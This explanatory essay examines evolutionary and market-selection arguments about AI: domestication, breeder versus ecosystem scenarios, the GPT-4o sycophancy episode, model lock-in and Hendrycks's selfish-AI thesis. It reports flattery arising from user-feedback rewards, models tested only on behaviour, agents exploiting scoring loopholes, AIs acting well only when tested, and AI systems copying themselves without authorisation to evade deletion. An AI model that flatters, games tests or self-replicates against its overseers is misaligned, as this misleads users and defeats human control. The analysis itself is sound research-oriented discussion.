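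Unwanted traits can also come along with wanted ones. Darwin noted that white cats with blue eyes are generally deaf, so breeding for that appearance tends to produce deaf cats. In 1967 American breeders released the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps but turned out to contain high levels of natural toxins. It came off the market in 1970. In Sober's terms, there was selection for good crisps and selection of high toxin levels. It would be true to say that the breeders chose both traits, but that wouldn't explain either one.

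### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are now *domesticated*, judging domestication by who controls reproduction. Cows are domesticated because farmers decide which ones breed. Most house cats choose their own mates, so they are only partly domesticated, and animals that escape and breed by themselves are feral. By this test AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

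Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two senses of selection, but their account of how domestication shapes traits is the part that bears on the sceptic's argument. Blind selection in the wild usually favours animals that look after themselves, while the results of domestication depend on what the breeders want. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and have killed or refused to breed from dogs that bit them. They have also bred fighting dogs to be vicious. Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe either, since an army could select systems for lethality.

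This is a good answer to the sceptic. People bred both spaniels and fighting dogs, so human choice alone cannot explain the temperament of either. We also need to know what the breeders were looking for, and a claim about that could be wrong.

For the same reason, domestication alone does not support a reassuring forecast. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out AI systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. They compare AI with aviation, where competition made flying safer because passengers, regulators and courts punished airlines whose planes crashed. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it needs evidence about what today's buyers and regulators reward. It would be false if customers cared little about deceit or couldn't detect it.

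Control of reproduction is also a disputed test of domestication. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) argues that domestic species emerged from a wider range of interactions than human control alone, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. Whether AI counts as domesticated may therefore matter less than which traits spread under which kind of control.

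### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, are less reassured by the comparison with farm animals. In their April 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), they distinguish a *breeder scenario*, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem scenario*, in which selection arises in an open environment and people gradually lose control.

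Tierra, an early experiment in digital evolution, was a safely enclosed ecosystem in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such systems produced parasites, and then parasites of the parasites. Nobody chose these programs for being parasites, so the sceptic's first premise is false for them.

The harder dispute is about the breeder scenario. Müller and colleagues argue that farmers have kept control partly because of the traits they selected. Breeding sheep for more wool, for example, doesn't make them better at opening gates. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research news release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that this will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

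Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and that these programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. The example shows that ability in one domain can grow without a wish to dominate. It is weaker evidence about systems that write code and use other computers, because those skills would help a system escape if anything led it to try. The release's two claims, "more able" and "more likely", need separate evidence, and the chess programs are evidence mainly against the second.

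Müller and colleagues also object that nobody is in charge of the breeding. With open-weight models, many users, hobbyists and competitors affect which versions spread, which they think resembles ecology more than husbandry. Even if a developer selects for docility, a platform that later uses the model may select for whatever keeps users engaged or gets past its filters. Boudry answers that domestication usually had many breeders. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops and dogs, often without any plan, and their different tastes pulled breeds in different directions. If a company selects chatbots for engagement, he says, the harm comes from people's desire for profit, as it does with cigarettes.

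Boudry is right that selection by many people differs from selection by blind nature. But his cigarette example assumes that somebody wants the harmful trait, or at least knows about it. Suppose a platform automatically promotes whichever chatbot people talk to longest. The winner might be funny, or it might make people anxious about ending the conversation, and the platform's staff don't have to know which. They want long conversations and unconsciously select the trait that produces them. Darwin's distinction between methodical and unconscious selection fits this case better than a choice between "breeder" and "ecosystem".

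The journal published a short version of Boudry's criticisms alongside *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) maintain that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to evaluate complex AI systems "phenotypically", by their outward behaviour. Testing behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation in a million. Testers who hold 100,000 conversations with it have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If 500 million people then have one conversation each, the model will do something disastrous in about 500 of them.

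In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that testers will probably see only behaviour and that this carries some risk. He points out that breeders were always in this position. For thousands of years they selected dogs by their appearance and behaviour, knowing nothing about genes.

Judging by behaviour doesn't make selection blind, and dog breeders did get mostly what they wanted. However, a dog with a rare and dangerous fault can bite only the people near it, while millions of people may be using the same weights when a fault like that appears in a model. Breeders also had generations to notice a problem, but developers replace their models within months.

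In a second letter to the journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds. The distinction risks being circular too. If people call a market a "breeder scenario" when its AI systems turn out docile and an "ecosystem" when they don't, the labels will fit any outcome and so cannot be used to predict which one will occur.

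### The flattering update

Testers can miss noticeable faults as well as hidden, one-in-a-million ones. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, with a fault that users could see within days. The model was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

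OpenAI trains such models partly by having them write responses, scoring the responses with several *reward signals*, and adjusting the models to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In its early assessment, the company said that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It noted that users' feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

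Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing model. The users who had the update seemed to like it, and it generally scored well on the company's other tests. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April. It reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

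Nobody had asked for a model that flattered people. OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, and users had only pressed a button under individual replies they liked. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The selection criterion was methodical, since engineers had deliberately added the feedback signal, but the selection of flattery was unconscious.

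This account comes from the company itself, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of the other changes. A cleaner test would be to train two versions that differed only in that signal, and have people who didn't know which was which count the flattering replies. If the counts were equal, the explanation would be wrong.

The test users liked the update, so by their choices it was fit, yet it lasted less than a week. If the sceptic says that OpenAI was the real chooser, then OpenAI chose the update on Thursday and rejected it on Monday. The sceptic's formula, "what is chosen is chosen", is true on both days and predicts neither decision. By contrast, an experiment could refute the claim that training on thumbs-up ratings makes models more flattering, because people reward replies that agree with them. That claim specifies a trait, an environment and a reason.

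The episode also illustrates the reply to revealed preference. OpenAI had two measures of the same model, users' immediate reactions and experienced testers' judgements, and the two conflicted. The testers' judgements were the better predictor of whether the update would last.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Many people were fond of GPT-4o even without the April update. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days the company brought the model back for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and users protested again.

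*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user called it a partner in a creative business, and another mourned a digital friend. Posts that mentioned losing the choice of model appealed to users' rights more often than other posts did (28% against 15%), so some of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change.

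*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, sorted using a smaller model related to GPT-4o. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement.

These figures describe campaigners rather than ChatGPT's users in general. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it reported that 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, because most users did not pay and may not have been able to choose it. If one user in twenty had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

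It is unclear whether the campaigners were defending the sycophancy that OpenAI had tried to remove. The press sometimes suggested that they were. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter for *Fortune*, described fans of an "overly agreeable" model revolting partly because its successor seemed cold. But the most sycophantic version had disappeared more than three months before the first protests, and people who praised GPT-4o mentioned warmth, creativity and continuity. Warmth and flattery may be hard to separate in a model, just as white fur and blue eyes are hard to separate from deafness in cats. The posts don't show which trait people would have kept if OpenAI had offered them one without the other.

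*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign as grief at losing a companion rather than a rational judgement about lost ability. It also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment itself a safety concern. Lai's posts about work suggest that grief is not the whole explanation, but the warning is still plausible as a claim about selection. A model whose users will campaign for it is more likely to stay in service than an equally capable model that nobody would miss.

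GPT-4o gained about six months in this way. OpenAI says it restored the model after some paying customers asked for more time and said they preferred its conversational style and warmth. It also says this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, through improvements to personality and new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. So GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT, but something like its style spread to later models. Whether GPT-4o was fit depends on whether we measure the survival of the model or of its style.

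Probably no one at OpenAI designed GPT-4o to inspire a campaign. People chose it for help or companionship, and their attachment affected which models OpenAI kept and what it built next. The sceptic can describe every step as a human choice, but that leaves out the feature of the model that made people choose as they did.

### When software does the choosing

Some of GPT-4o's users also had a model chosen for them by a *router*, a program that decides which model answers a message. In September 2025, Wu reports, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, whichever one the user had selected. Someone could therefore choose GPT-4o and get an answer from GPT-5, and a count of answers would record this as use of GPT-5.

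The sceptic's first premise is false of those answers, at least as it stands. He could amend it by saying that people designed the router, so its decisions are indirectly human choices. That is true, but the decision to install a router lies equally behind every answer it assigns. It therefore cannot explain why one model gets more conversations than another, whereas the router's rule can.

A rule of this kind can make selection claims easier to test. Suppose a router sends each request to the cheapest model that scores at least 80 on a fixed test. Model X scores 82 and costs a dollar per million tokens, while model Y scores 95 and costs two dollars. X gets every request despite Y's higher score. If Y's price falls to 90 cents, Y gets every request. Human customers want different things, so a price cut usually wins over only some of them, but one widely used rule could shift a whole market's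 usage overnight. Anyone who knows the rule can forecast this without seeing any usage figures, and the forecast will fail if the router doesn't work that way.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, may also have to pick models and tools for themselves. In that case nobody may have written a rule for the choice, and the agent's tendencies come from its training. An experimenter can still discover those tendencies by offering the agent the same two tools ten thousand times, changing only the price, the order or the name. If swapping the names reverses the agent's choice, the choice depends on the names and not on the quality of the tools. This test would be hard to run on a company's purchasing department, because the staff would remember earlier offers.

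Such an agent could favour traits that no person wants. If it preferred tools with confident descriptions, for instance, developers would gain by writing such descriptions for bad tools. The agent's owner would see only finished tasks, so this would be unconscious selection with even less human attention than Mr Buckley gave his sheep.

Software can also select which AI systems reproduce. In an experimental system called the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program picks a coding agent from an archive, a language model writes a modified version of it, and the system tests the new version's programming skill. Agents that do well are more likely to become parents. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry answers that it is still domestication, because people chose the tests. People did choose the tests, but they didn't choose every trait of the agents that pass them. An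 agent might do well by exploiting a loophole in the scoring, and its descendants could inherit the trick.

Human choice is no longer involved if an AI system copies itself. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without an explicit instruction to do so, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. If such copies varied and competed outside a laboratory, their fitness would depend on traits such as the ability to find new machines and avoid deletion, whether or not anyone liked them. Boudry agrees that they would be hard to eradicate, since every imperfect attempt would spare the copies best at evading it. But he expects defenders to keep them in check, as they have with computer viruses.

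A simpler router, which sends each request to whichever model is already the most popular, would come closer to what the sceptic has in mind. It would choose a model because that model had spread, and the choice would spread it further. This would still be a causal loop rather than a circular definition, since each day's traffic would depend on the previous day's. But the model's own traits would matter only for how it gained its first lead, which could have happened by chance.

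## Winner-take-all markets and the failure of expected spread

Suppose model A has a 1% chance of gaining 10 million users and otherwise gains none, while model B is certain to gain 50,000. A's expected number of users is 100,000, twice B's, so A is twice as fit under the original propensity definition. But B has a 99% chance of finishing ahead, so a model can have higher expected spread and still be less likely to win.

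The expected number is still useful to some people, such as an investor who backs a hundred independent models like A. That investor has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one success would bring twice as many users as a hundred models like B combined. But anyone forecasting which of the two models will have more users next year should bet on B. The geometric mean doesn't solve the problem, because it is zero for A, which has some chance of having no users.

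Prospects like A's are typical of a *winner-take-all market*, in which small or accidental early leads grow until one or a few products get most of the use. A router that sends every request to the most popular model would create such a market. Word of mouth can have a similar effect, and so can improvements that a developer makes by learning from many users.

### Copying a random user

The simplest model of a self-reinforcing market is an urn containing one black ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The mathematician George Pólya worked out the long-run result in 1930, and *A Diagnostic for Lock-in* (Kattuman and Lewis, 2007) applies it to two competing firms.

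Suppose this time that no platform promotes Alder or Birch, the two names for one set of weights. Each starts with one user, and each newcomer copies a randomly chosen existing user. The first newcomer is equally likely to pick either. If she picks Alder, it then has two of the three users, so the second newcomer picks Alder with probability 2/3.

| First two newcomers | Probability | Alder's users, out of 4 |
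|---|---|---|
| Alder, Alder | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 3 |
| Alder, Birch | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 2 |
| Birch, Alder | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 2 |
| Birch, Birch | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1 |

Alder is therefore equally likely to have one, two or three users. The same thing happens with any number of newcomers, $n$. Each particular order in which $k$ of them choose Alder has the first probability below, and the second factor is the number of such orders:

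$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}\times\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The result doesn't depend on $k$, so every possible total is equally likely. In the long run, Alder's share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Its expected share is 50%, but one of the two models ends with more than 75% of users in half of histories, and with more than 90% in a fifth of them. If a million newcomers had each tossed a coin instead of copying someone, Alder's share would almost certainly have been within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

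The size of the effect depends on how much each choice adds to the existing number of users:

| Users of each model at the start | Users added by each choice | Chance that one model ends above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 10 | 81% |

A company that picks a model for its whole staff might add ten users with one choice. Early choices matter most in every version because each later choice adds a smaller fraction to the total.

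### When one product takes everything

In Pólya's urn, a new customer's chance of choosing a product equals the product's current share. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* (Oliveira, 2018) considers a more general model, in which the chance is proportional to $n^p$, where $n$ is the number of customers the product already has. If $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary urn. If $p$ is greater than 1, the feedback is stronger, and from some point on one product gains every new customer. If $p$ is less than 1, the shares even out over time, though if $p$ is above one half, one product still ends up permanently in front.

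With $p$ equal to 2, the market can be decided almost immediately. If the first newcomer chooses Alder, it leads by two users to one, and the next newcomer chooses it with probability 2²/(2² + 1²), or 4/5. There is a 54% chance that every newcomer after the first also chooses Alder.

The economist W. Brian Arthur found in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that one product could take the whole market even if buyers disagreed about which was better. He published the argument in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of car buyers prefer petrol and half prefer steam. They arrive in random order and buy one car each, and both technologies improve as more people adopt them. Buyers follow their own taste unless the other technology is at least five cars ahead, because its extra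 improvement then outweighs their preference.

The difference in sales then goes up or down by one at random until one technology is five cars ahead, which takes 25 buyers on average. After that, everyone buys the leading technology. Arthur proved that, under his assumptions, one technology eventually takes all future sales with probability one. Someone who knew every buyer's preferences, but not the order in which they arrive, could predict that one technology would take over the market, but not which one.

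The buyers' preferences still affect the odds. If steam's supporters hold out until petrol is 15 cars ahead, while petrol's supporters give up when steam is five ahead, steam has a 75% chance of taking the market and petrol has a 25% chance. Steam's advantage is a propensity that depends on a trait, its ability to inspire stronger loyalty.

Arthur concluded that when technologies improve with use, the one that is fittest in the long run is not guaranteed to survive. The claim "the fittest technology survives" could therefore be false, because he did not use "fittest" to mean "most widely adopted." He also warned historians not to assume that a dominant technology must have been superior. In his example, petrol cars gained a decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars.

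Claims that the wrong technology won are hard to establish, because nobody knows how good steam cars would have become after a century of investment. Kattuman and Lewis note that other economists have disputed the standard examples of inferior winners. They prefer the ordinary urn to Arthur's stronger feedback partly because stable markets with one dominant firm and several smaller ones are arguably more common than monopolies. Arthur acknowledged that both technologies could survive if the gains from further adoption levelled off.

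### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

A real market has only one history, so researchers cannot observe how else it might have turned out. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this by creating several markets that started out the same. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to as many songs as they liked, and they rated each one they heard and decided whether to download it.

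A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where participants also saw how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

The team ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first experiment, participants saw the songs in a random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw the most downloaded songs at the top of a list, which made popularity harder to ignore.

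Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. This measure isn't circular, even though it also comes from people's choices, because it was used to predict the behaviour of other people, and nobody in the independent group could see which songs were popular. Downloads also agreed with the ratings. In the first experiment, the correlation between a song's average rating and the fraction of its listeners who downloaded it was 0.87.

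In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Songs' shares of downloads also varied from world to world. Some of this variation was bound to occur by chance, since a song in the first experiment averaged only about 17 downloads per world. To measure how much, Salganik and colleagues split the independent group into random halves a thousand times and compared the halves. Shares differed significantly more between worlds than between halves.

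Quality only partly determined a song's success. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable market share, because they could be modest or enormous successes. Songs of middling quality had the least predictable rank.

Inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment than in the first. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to stronger social influence, but comparing the two experiments is less secure than making comparisons within each one. About 36% of participants were female in the first experiment and 74% in the second. Sorting the list also put popular songs at the top, so some participants may have clicked on the top song without caring about its popularity.

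*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, tested the effect of popularity more directly by showing some of them an inverted ranking, in which the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The songs had not changed, so the false ranking must have caused the difference, just as the printed wings must have caused the difference in survival between the artificial moths.

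### What a single history cannot reveal

The eight worlds started with the same songs, the same download counts and groups of people who differed only by chance, so their results are repeated trials of the same process. If a song finishes near the top in seven worlds and in the middle in the eighth, we learn something about its propensity to succeed. From the eighth world alone, we might conclude that the song is mediocre.

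Observing one world for longer would not replace observing the other seven. A thousand tosses reveal a coin's bias because the tosses are independent. In Pólya's urn, newcomers copy earlier users, so early results affect all later ones. Once Alder has 9,000 of the first 10,000 users, its share will almost certainly stay within about a percentage point of 90%, even if another billion people join. More data would measure Alder's share more precisely, but would not reveal that Birch had been just as likely to get 90% of the market.

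Arthur calls a process *ergodic* if small events average out, so that different histories lead to the same result. Independent coin tosses are ergodic, but the urn is not. A stable market share is good evidence of a product's underlying appeal only if the market behaves more like the coin tosses than the urn.

Even eight histories are too few to reveal a rare success. Model A has a 1% chance of reaching 10 million users, so it would have a 92% chance of failing in all eight, and would then look the same as a model that could never succeed. A 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once would require about 300 histories.

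A marketplace for AI models could run a similar experiment by dividing new customers into eight random groups and showing each group a popularity ranking based only on that group's use. If the same new model came first in all eight, early luck within the groups would be a poor explanation of its success. If a different model came first in each, the ranking in the ordinary marketplace would be weak evidence of which model was best. The groups would not be fully independent, because customers in different groups would read the same news and might talk to one another.

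### Concentration and turnover among AI models

Use of open-weight models is extremely concentrated. Bhandari and colleagues, whose measure of "relative fitness" is a logarithm of the number of fine-tuned models, also counted downloads on Hugging Face. They found that 249 of 714,018 models (0.035%) accounted for 80% of all downloads. Fine-tuning was also concentrated, with 52 of 4,121 base models accounting for 80% of fine-tuned models.

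The average is a poor guide to what happens to a model in such a population. The top 249 models averaged about 2,300 times the overall mean number of downloads, and the rest averaged only a fifth of it.

But concentration doesn't show that early luck determined which models succeeded. Some uploads are probably tests or minor variants that nobody expected to spread, while others are the main releases of large companies, so downloads would be very unequal even if nobody knew what anyone else had chosen. Some songs in the Music Lab's independent group were also more popular than others. The evidence for social influence was the additional inequality in the eight worlds, and Hugging Face has no independent group for comparison.

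Usage on OpenRouter was also concentrated, but the leading model usually changed every few months. The ten most used models in December 2025 had about 60% of tokens, according to Demirer and colleagues, though all ten were less than a year old. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the dominant models early in the year, had a negligible share by the end.

Companies changed places as well. Anthropic's share reached 50% early in 2025 after it released new Claude models. Google then overtook it, with just over 40% by the middle of the year. From late August, xAI took a substantial share from both. Among open models, Aubakirova and colleagues found that two DeepSeek models consistently had more than half of the tokens in late 2024. A year later, no open model had more than a quarter.

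Turnover seems to have remained high in 2026, since newly arrived models processed most of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in July. These figures are evidence against permanent lock-in to a single model, at least on marketplaces where switching is easy. In Arthur's model, buyers choose once and no third technology arrives, whereas OpenRouter's customers can choose again with every request and developers keep releasing new AI models. Switching is harder for many customers elsewhere, so their markets may be closer to Arthur's model.

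But early luck can still matter when the leading model changes often. Suppose three equally good models appear in the same month, and one becomes the default in a popular app by chance. Its lead might grow for half a year and then disappear when a better model comes out. Luck would have decided which of the three led, even though the lead was temporary. OpenRouter also publishes rankings of models by token use, which Demirer and colleagues describe as influential. Its customers therefore see something like the sorted list in the second Music Lab experiment.

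Researchers could measure how much a high ranking attracts customers. If a page displays only the top 20 models, they could compare many models that just made the list with many that just missed it. The two groups should be similar in quality, so if the listed models grew faster, their visibility would probably be the reason. If both groups grew at the same rate, that would suggest customers choose in some other way.

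### What can replace the average

A model's propensity to spread is a whole set of probabilities. The propensity interpretation does not depend on average spread, because these probabilities can be used in three other ways.

Comparing the whole distributions of outcomes leaves nothing out, and it sometimes gives a clear ranking. If one model is at least as likely as another to reach any given number of users, and more likely to reach some numbers, it is reasonable to call it fitter whatever measure we prefer. A and B can't be ranked this way, because B is more likely to reach any total up to 50,000 and A is more likely to reach any total from there to 10 million. We can't say which is fitter until we specify what kind of success matters.

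Defining fitness as the chance of finishing first suits a forecaster who has to name a winner. It makes "the fitter model will probably beat its rival" true by definition, but "B is fitter than A" remains a factual claim, because it depends on the two models' chances. This definition ignores the size of a win, and it makes a model's fitness depend on the other competitors. Suppose B competes against a hundred independent risky models like A. B finishes first only if all of them fail, which has a 37% chance, so one of the risky models will probably win. But each risky model has only a 0.6% chance of finishing first, so B is far more likely to win than any one of them. An observer who studied only winners could wrongly conclude that taking risks gives a model its best chance of winning.

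A researcher can estimate the effect of a trait such as speed or price by comparing many models that differ in it, even though she can observe each model's spread only once. But average spread is a poor measure when she has few releases. If she samples 20 models like A, there is an 82% chance that all of them will fail and the average will be zero. If even one succeeds, the average will be at least 500,000, so it can never be close to the expected 100,000. The proportion of models that pass a fixed mark, such as 10,000 users, is much less sensitive to a single huge success. She should choose the mark before seeing the results, because B-type models do better at a mark of 10,000 and A-type models do better at a mark of a million.

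The third approach is the best for most claims that selection favours a kind of AI system, because those claims are about traits. The Music Lab results also support it more directly than the others. Salganik and colleagues could not have predicted any song's exact share, but songs that people liked when they chose independently did better on average when people could see one another's choices.

### Whether the luck counts as drift

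The split between Alder and Birch in the urn is drift, or change due to chance rather than differences in fitness, because the models were identical and started with equal numbers of users. This is true even if Alder ends with a 90% share.

The urn resembles a "founder effect" in genetics, a kind of biological drift in which a few individuals start a new population, for example on an island, and a gene that happens to be common among them remains common among their descendants. Arthur compares competition between self-reinforcing technologies to this effect in a passage quoted in Snarkmarket's *Path-Dependence, Increasing Returns, and Technological Competition* (2009). The first few users of an AI model could have a similar influence on later users.

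Once Alder has 90% of users, it has a better chance of attracting the next one, so its expected spread is higher from then on. Its later growth still isn't selection, because the advantage comes from its market position rather than its weights, and Birch would have had the same advantage if the first few newcomers had chosen differently. Brandon's plants on contaminated soil are a close parallel, since he counted the result as drift even though the soil harmed them.

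An unpredictable event can still be selection rather than drift, though. Arthur defines "small events" as those outside an observer's knowledge, which could include a platform's private decision to promote the fastest model. That would be selection for speed, even though it would look like luck to the observer.

When products differ, chance and selection can both contribute to the same result. In the example where steam had a 75% chance of taking the market, stronger loyalty made steam the favourite, but its victory could still have depended on the order in which buyers arrived. No calculation can divide that one victory into a part due to loyalty and a part due to luck, but an experimenter could estimate how much early luck matters in general by giving the initial lead to steam in some trials and to petrol in others. The lead would matter more than the difference in loyalty if the early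 leader usually won, whichever technology it was, and less if steam usually won from behind.

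## Which selection claims about AI are true by definition

Even where early luck determines which AI system wins, traits can affect a system's chances, and most published arguments about AI evolution are about traits such as deception or obedience. Some claims in these arguments are *definitional*, meaning they are true because of what their words mean. Others are *theorems*, which follow from stated assumptions. No observation can refute a theorem, but its assumptions may not hold in any real market. The rest are *empirical*, so they could turn out to be false. Changing the definition of "fitness" can move a claim from one category to another.

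### Hendrycks's two claims about fitness

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. His argument relies on a harmless claim, that fitter AIs will be adopted more, and a worrying one, that deceptive or self-interested AIs will be fitter in competitive markets.

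Hendrycks defines fitness as propagation, which makes "fitter AIs will be adopted more" true by definition. The claim is hardly more informative if fitness means a propensity to spread.

"Deceptive AIs will be fitter" is empirical on either definition, because a tester can find out whether a system deceives people without counting its users. Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect it:

- **Appearing useful.** Developers reward models for answers that human raters believe. When a model knows more than its raters, this can reward it for telling them what they expect to hear.
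- **Being hard to remove.** If one AI is easy to switch off and another is tightly integrated into a company's daily work, the company is more likely to switch off the first.
- **Gaining power.** An agent with more influence and resources can do more for its owner, who then has more reason to keep using it.
- **Having weak constraints.** An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law".

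He also explains why testing might not remove such agents. People have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either, partly because many offenders behave well when they might be caught. Volkswagen programmed its cars to run cleanly during emissions tests and pollute more on the road. An AI that could recognise a test might similarly behave well only while being tested.

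These reasons are plausible, but each depends on facts about the market. Suppose two agents earn their owners the same amount, except that one also takes illegal shortcuts worth an extra $20,000 a year. If getting caught costs $500,000, the shortcuts pay off only when the yearly chance of getting caught is below 4%. Having more options is also an advantage only if other people don't react to them, and some customers might react by paying extra for an agent that cannot break the law.

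An experimenter could test the claim by giving companies agents that do equally good work, some of which exaggerate their results. It would support Hendrycks if companies kept the exaggerating agents longer, and count against him in that market if they dropped them sooner. OpenAI quickly withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, which is a small piece of evidence against him, but users could see the flattery, and he is mainly worried about deception that nobody notices.

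The word "selfish" raises the problem of circularity again. Hendrycks defines selfishness by behaviour rather than intention. A selfish agent acts in ways that increase the propagation of its own information, often at the expense of others. If fitness is also defined as propagation, "selection favours selfish AIs" nearly means that AIs that do what makes them propagate will propagate. The definition is also broad. One of his examples of selfish behaviour is an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless, and by that standard a dishwasher that replaces a kitchen porter is also selfish. Even if selection favours selfish AIs in this sense, it doesn't follow that it favours AIs that lie to their owners or resist being switched off.

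He makes a similar mistake about self-preservation, writing that an AI that does not preserve itself is "by definition" less likely to propagate. A chess program does nothing to preserve itself, yet it can spread because people like it and copy it. An AI that resisted being switched off might spread less if its owners noticed and replaced it.

### Minimal selection and blind selection

In his slides, Hendrycks says that his argument differs from others about AI risk because it makes the danger a question of degree, not of whether it will arise at all. His reason is that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that they do, but argue that Hendrycks then changes what he means by selection. In outline, the argument they criticise is:

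1. AI systems vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, so they undergo natural selection.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.
3. Therefore, natural selection will tend to make AI systems selfish.

The first step uses a minimal sense of "natural selection" that covers almost anything that varies and gets copied, including browsers and cocker spaniels. The evidence for the second step comes from blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses what gets copied. Hendrycks's examples include lions that kill other males' cubs and cuckoos that leave their eggs in other birds' nests. If "natural selection" has the minimal sense in both steps, the second step has to allow for dogs bred to be meek. If it has the blind sense in both, the first step no longer follows from Lewontin's conditions, since people choose most AI systems. The conclusion could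 still be true, but this argument doesn't establish it.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection in an appendix, where he explains why he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection. He argues that people nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices reflect competition more than their ideals. A careful developer who bred selfishness out of its agents might find them less competitive, while other developers kept building selfish ones. He therefore regards nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. He also quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection "is not of theoretical importance within biology itself".

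Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they say it is decisive for predicting which traits will spread. Their argument is stronger, although Hendrycks is right that a buyer may have little freedom. A hospital that has to cut costs may buy the cheapest model whatever its director would prefer. The need to cut costs explains why the hospital selects for cheapness, but neither that need nor the label "natural selection" shows whether cheap models are more deceptive than expensive ones.

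Nuclear power is a counterexample to the claim that competition always makes a technology more dangerous, but it is weak evidence about AI. Boudry and Friederich point out that critics once expected competing nuclear energy providers to lower their safety standards, yet nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy. They add that regulators may find AI harder to control, because it has far more uses and its designers understand its workings less well.

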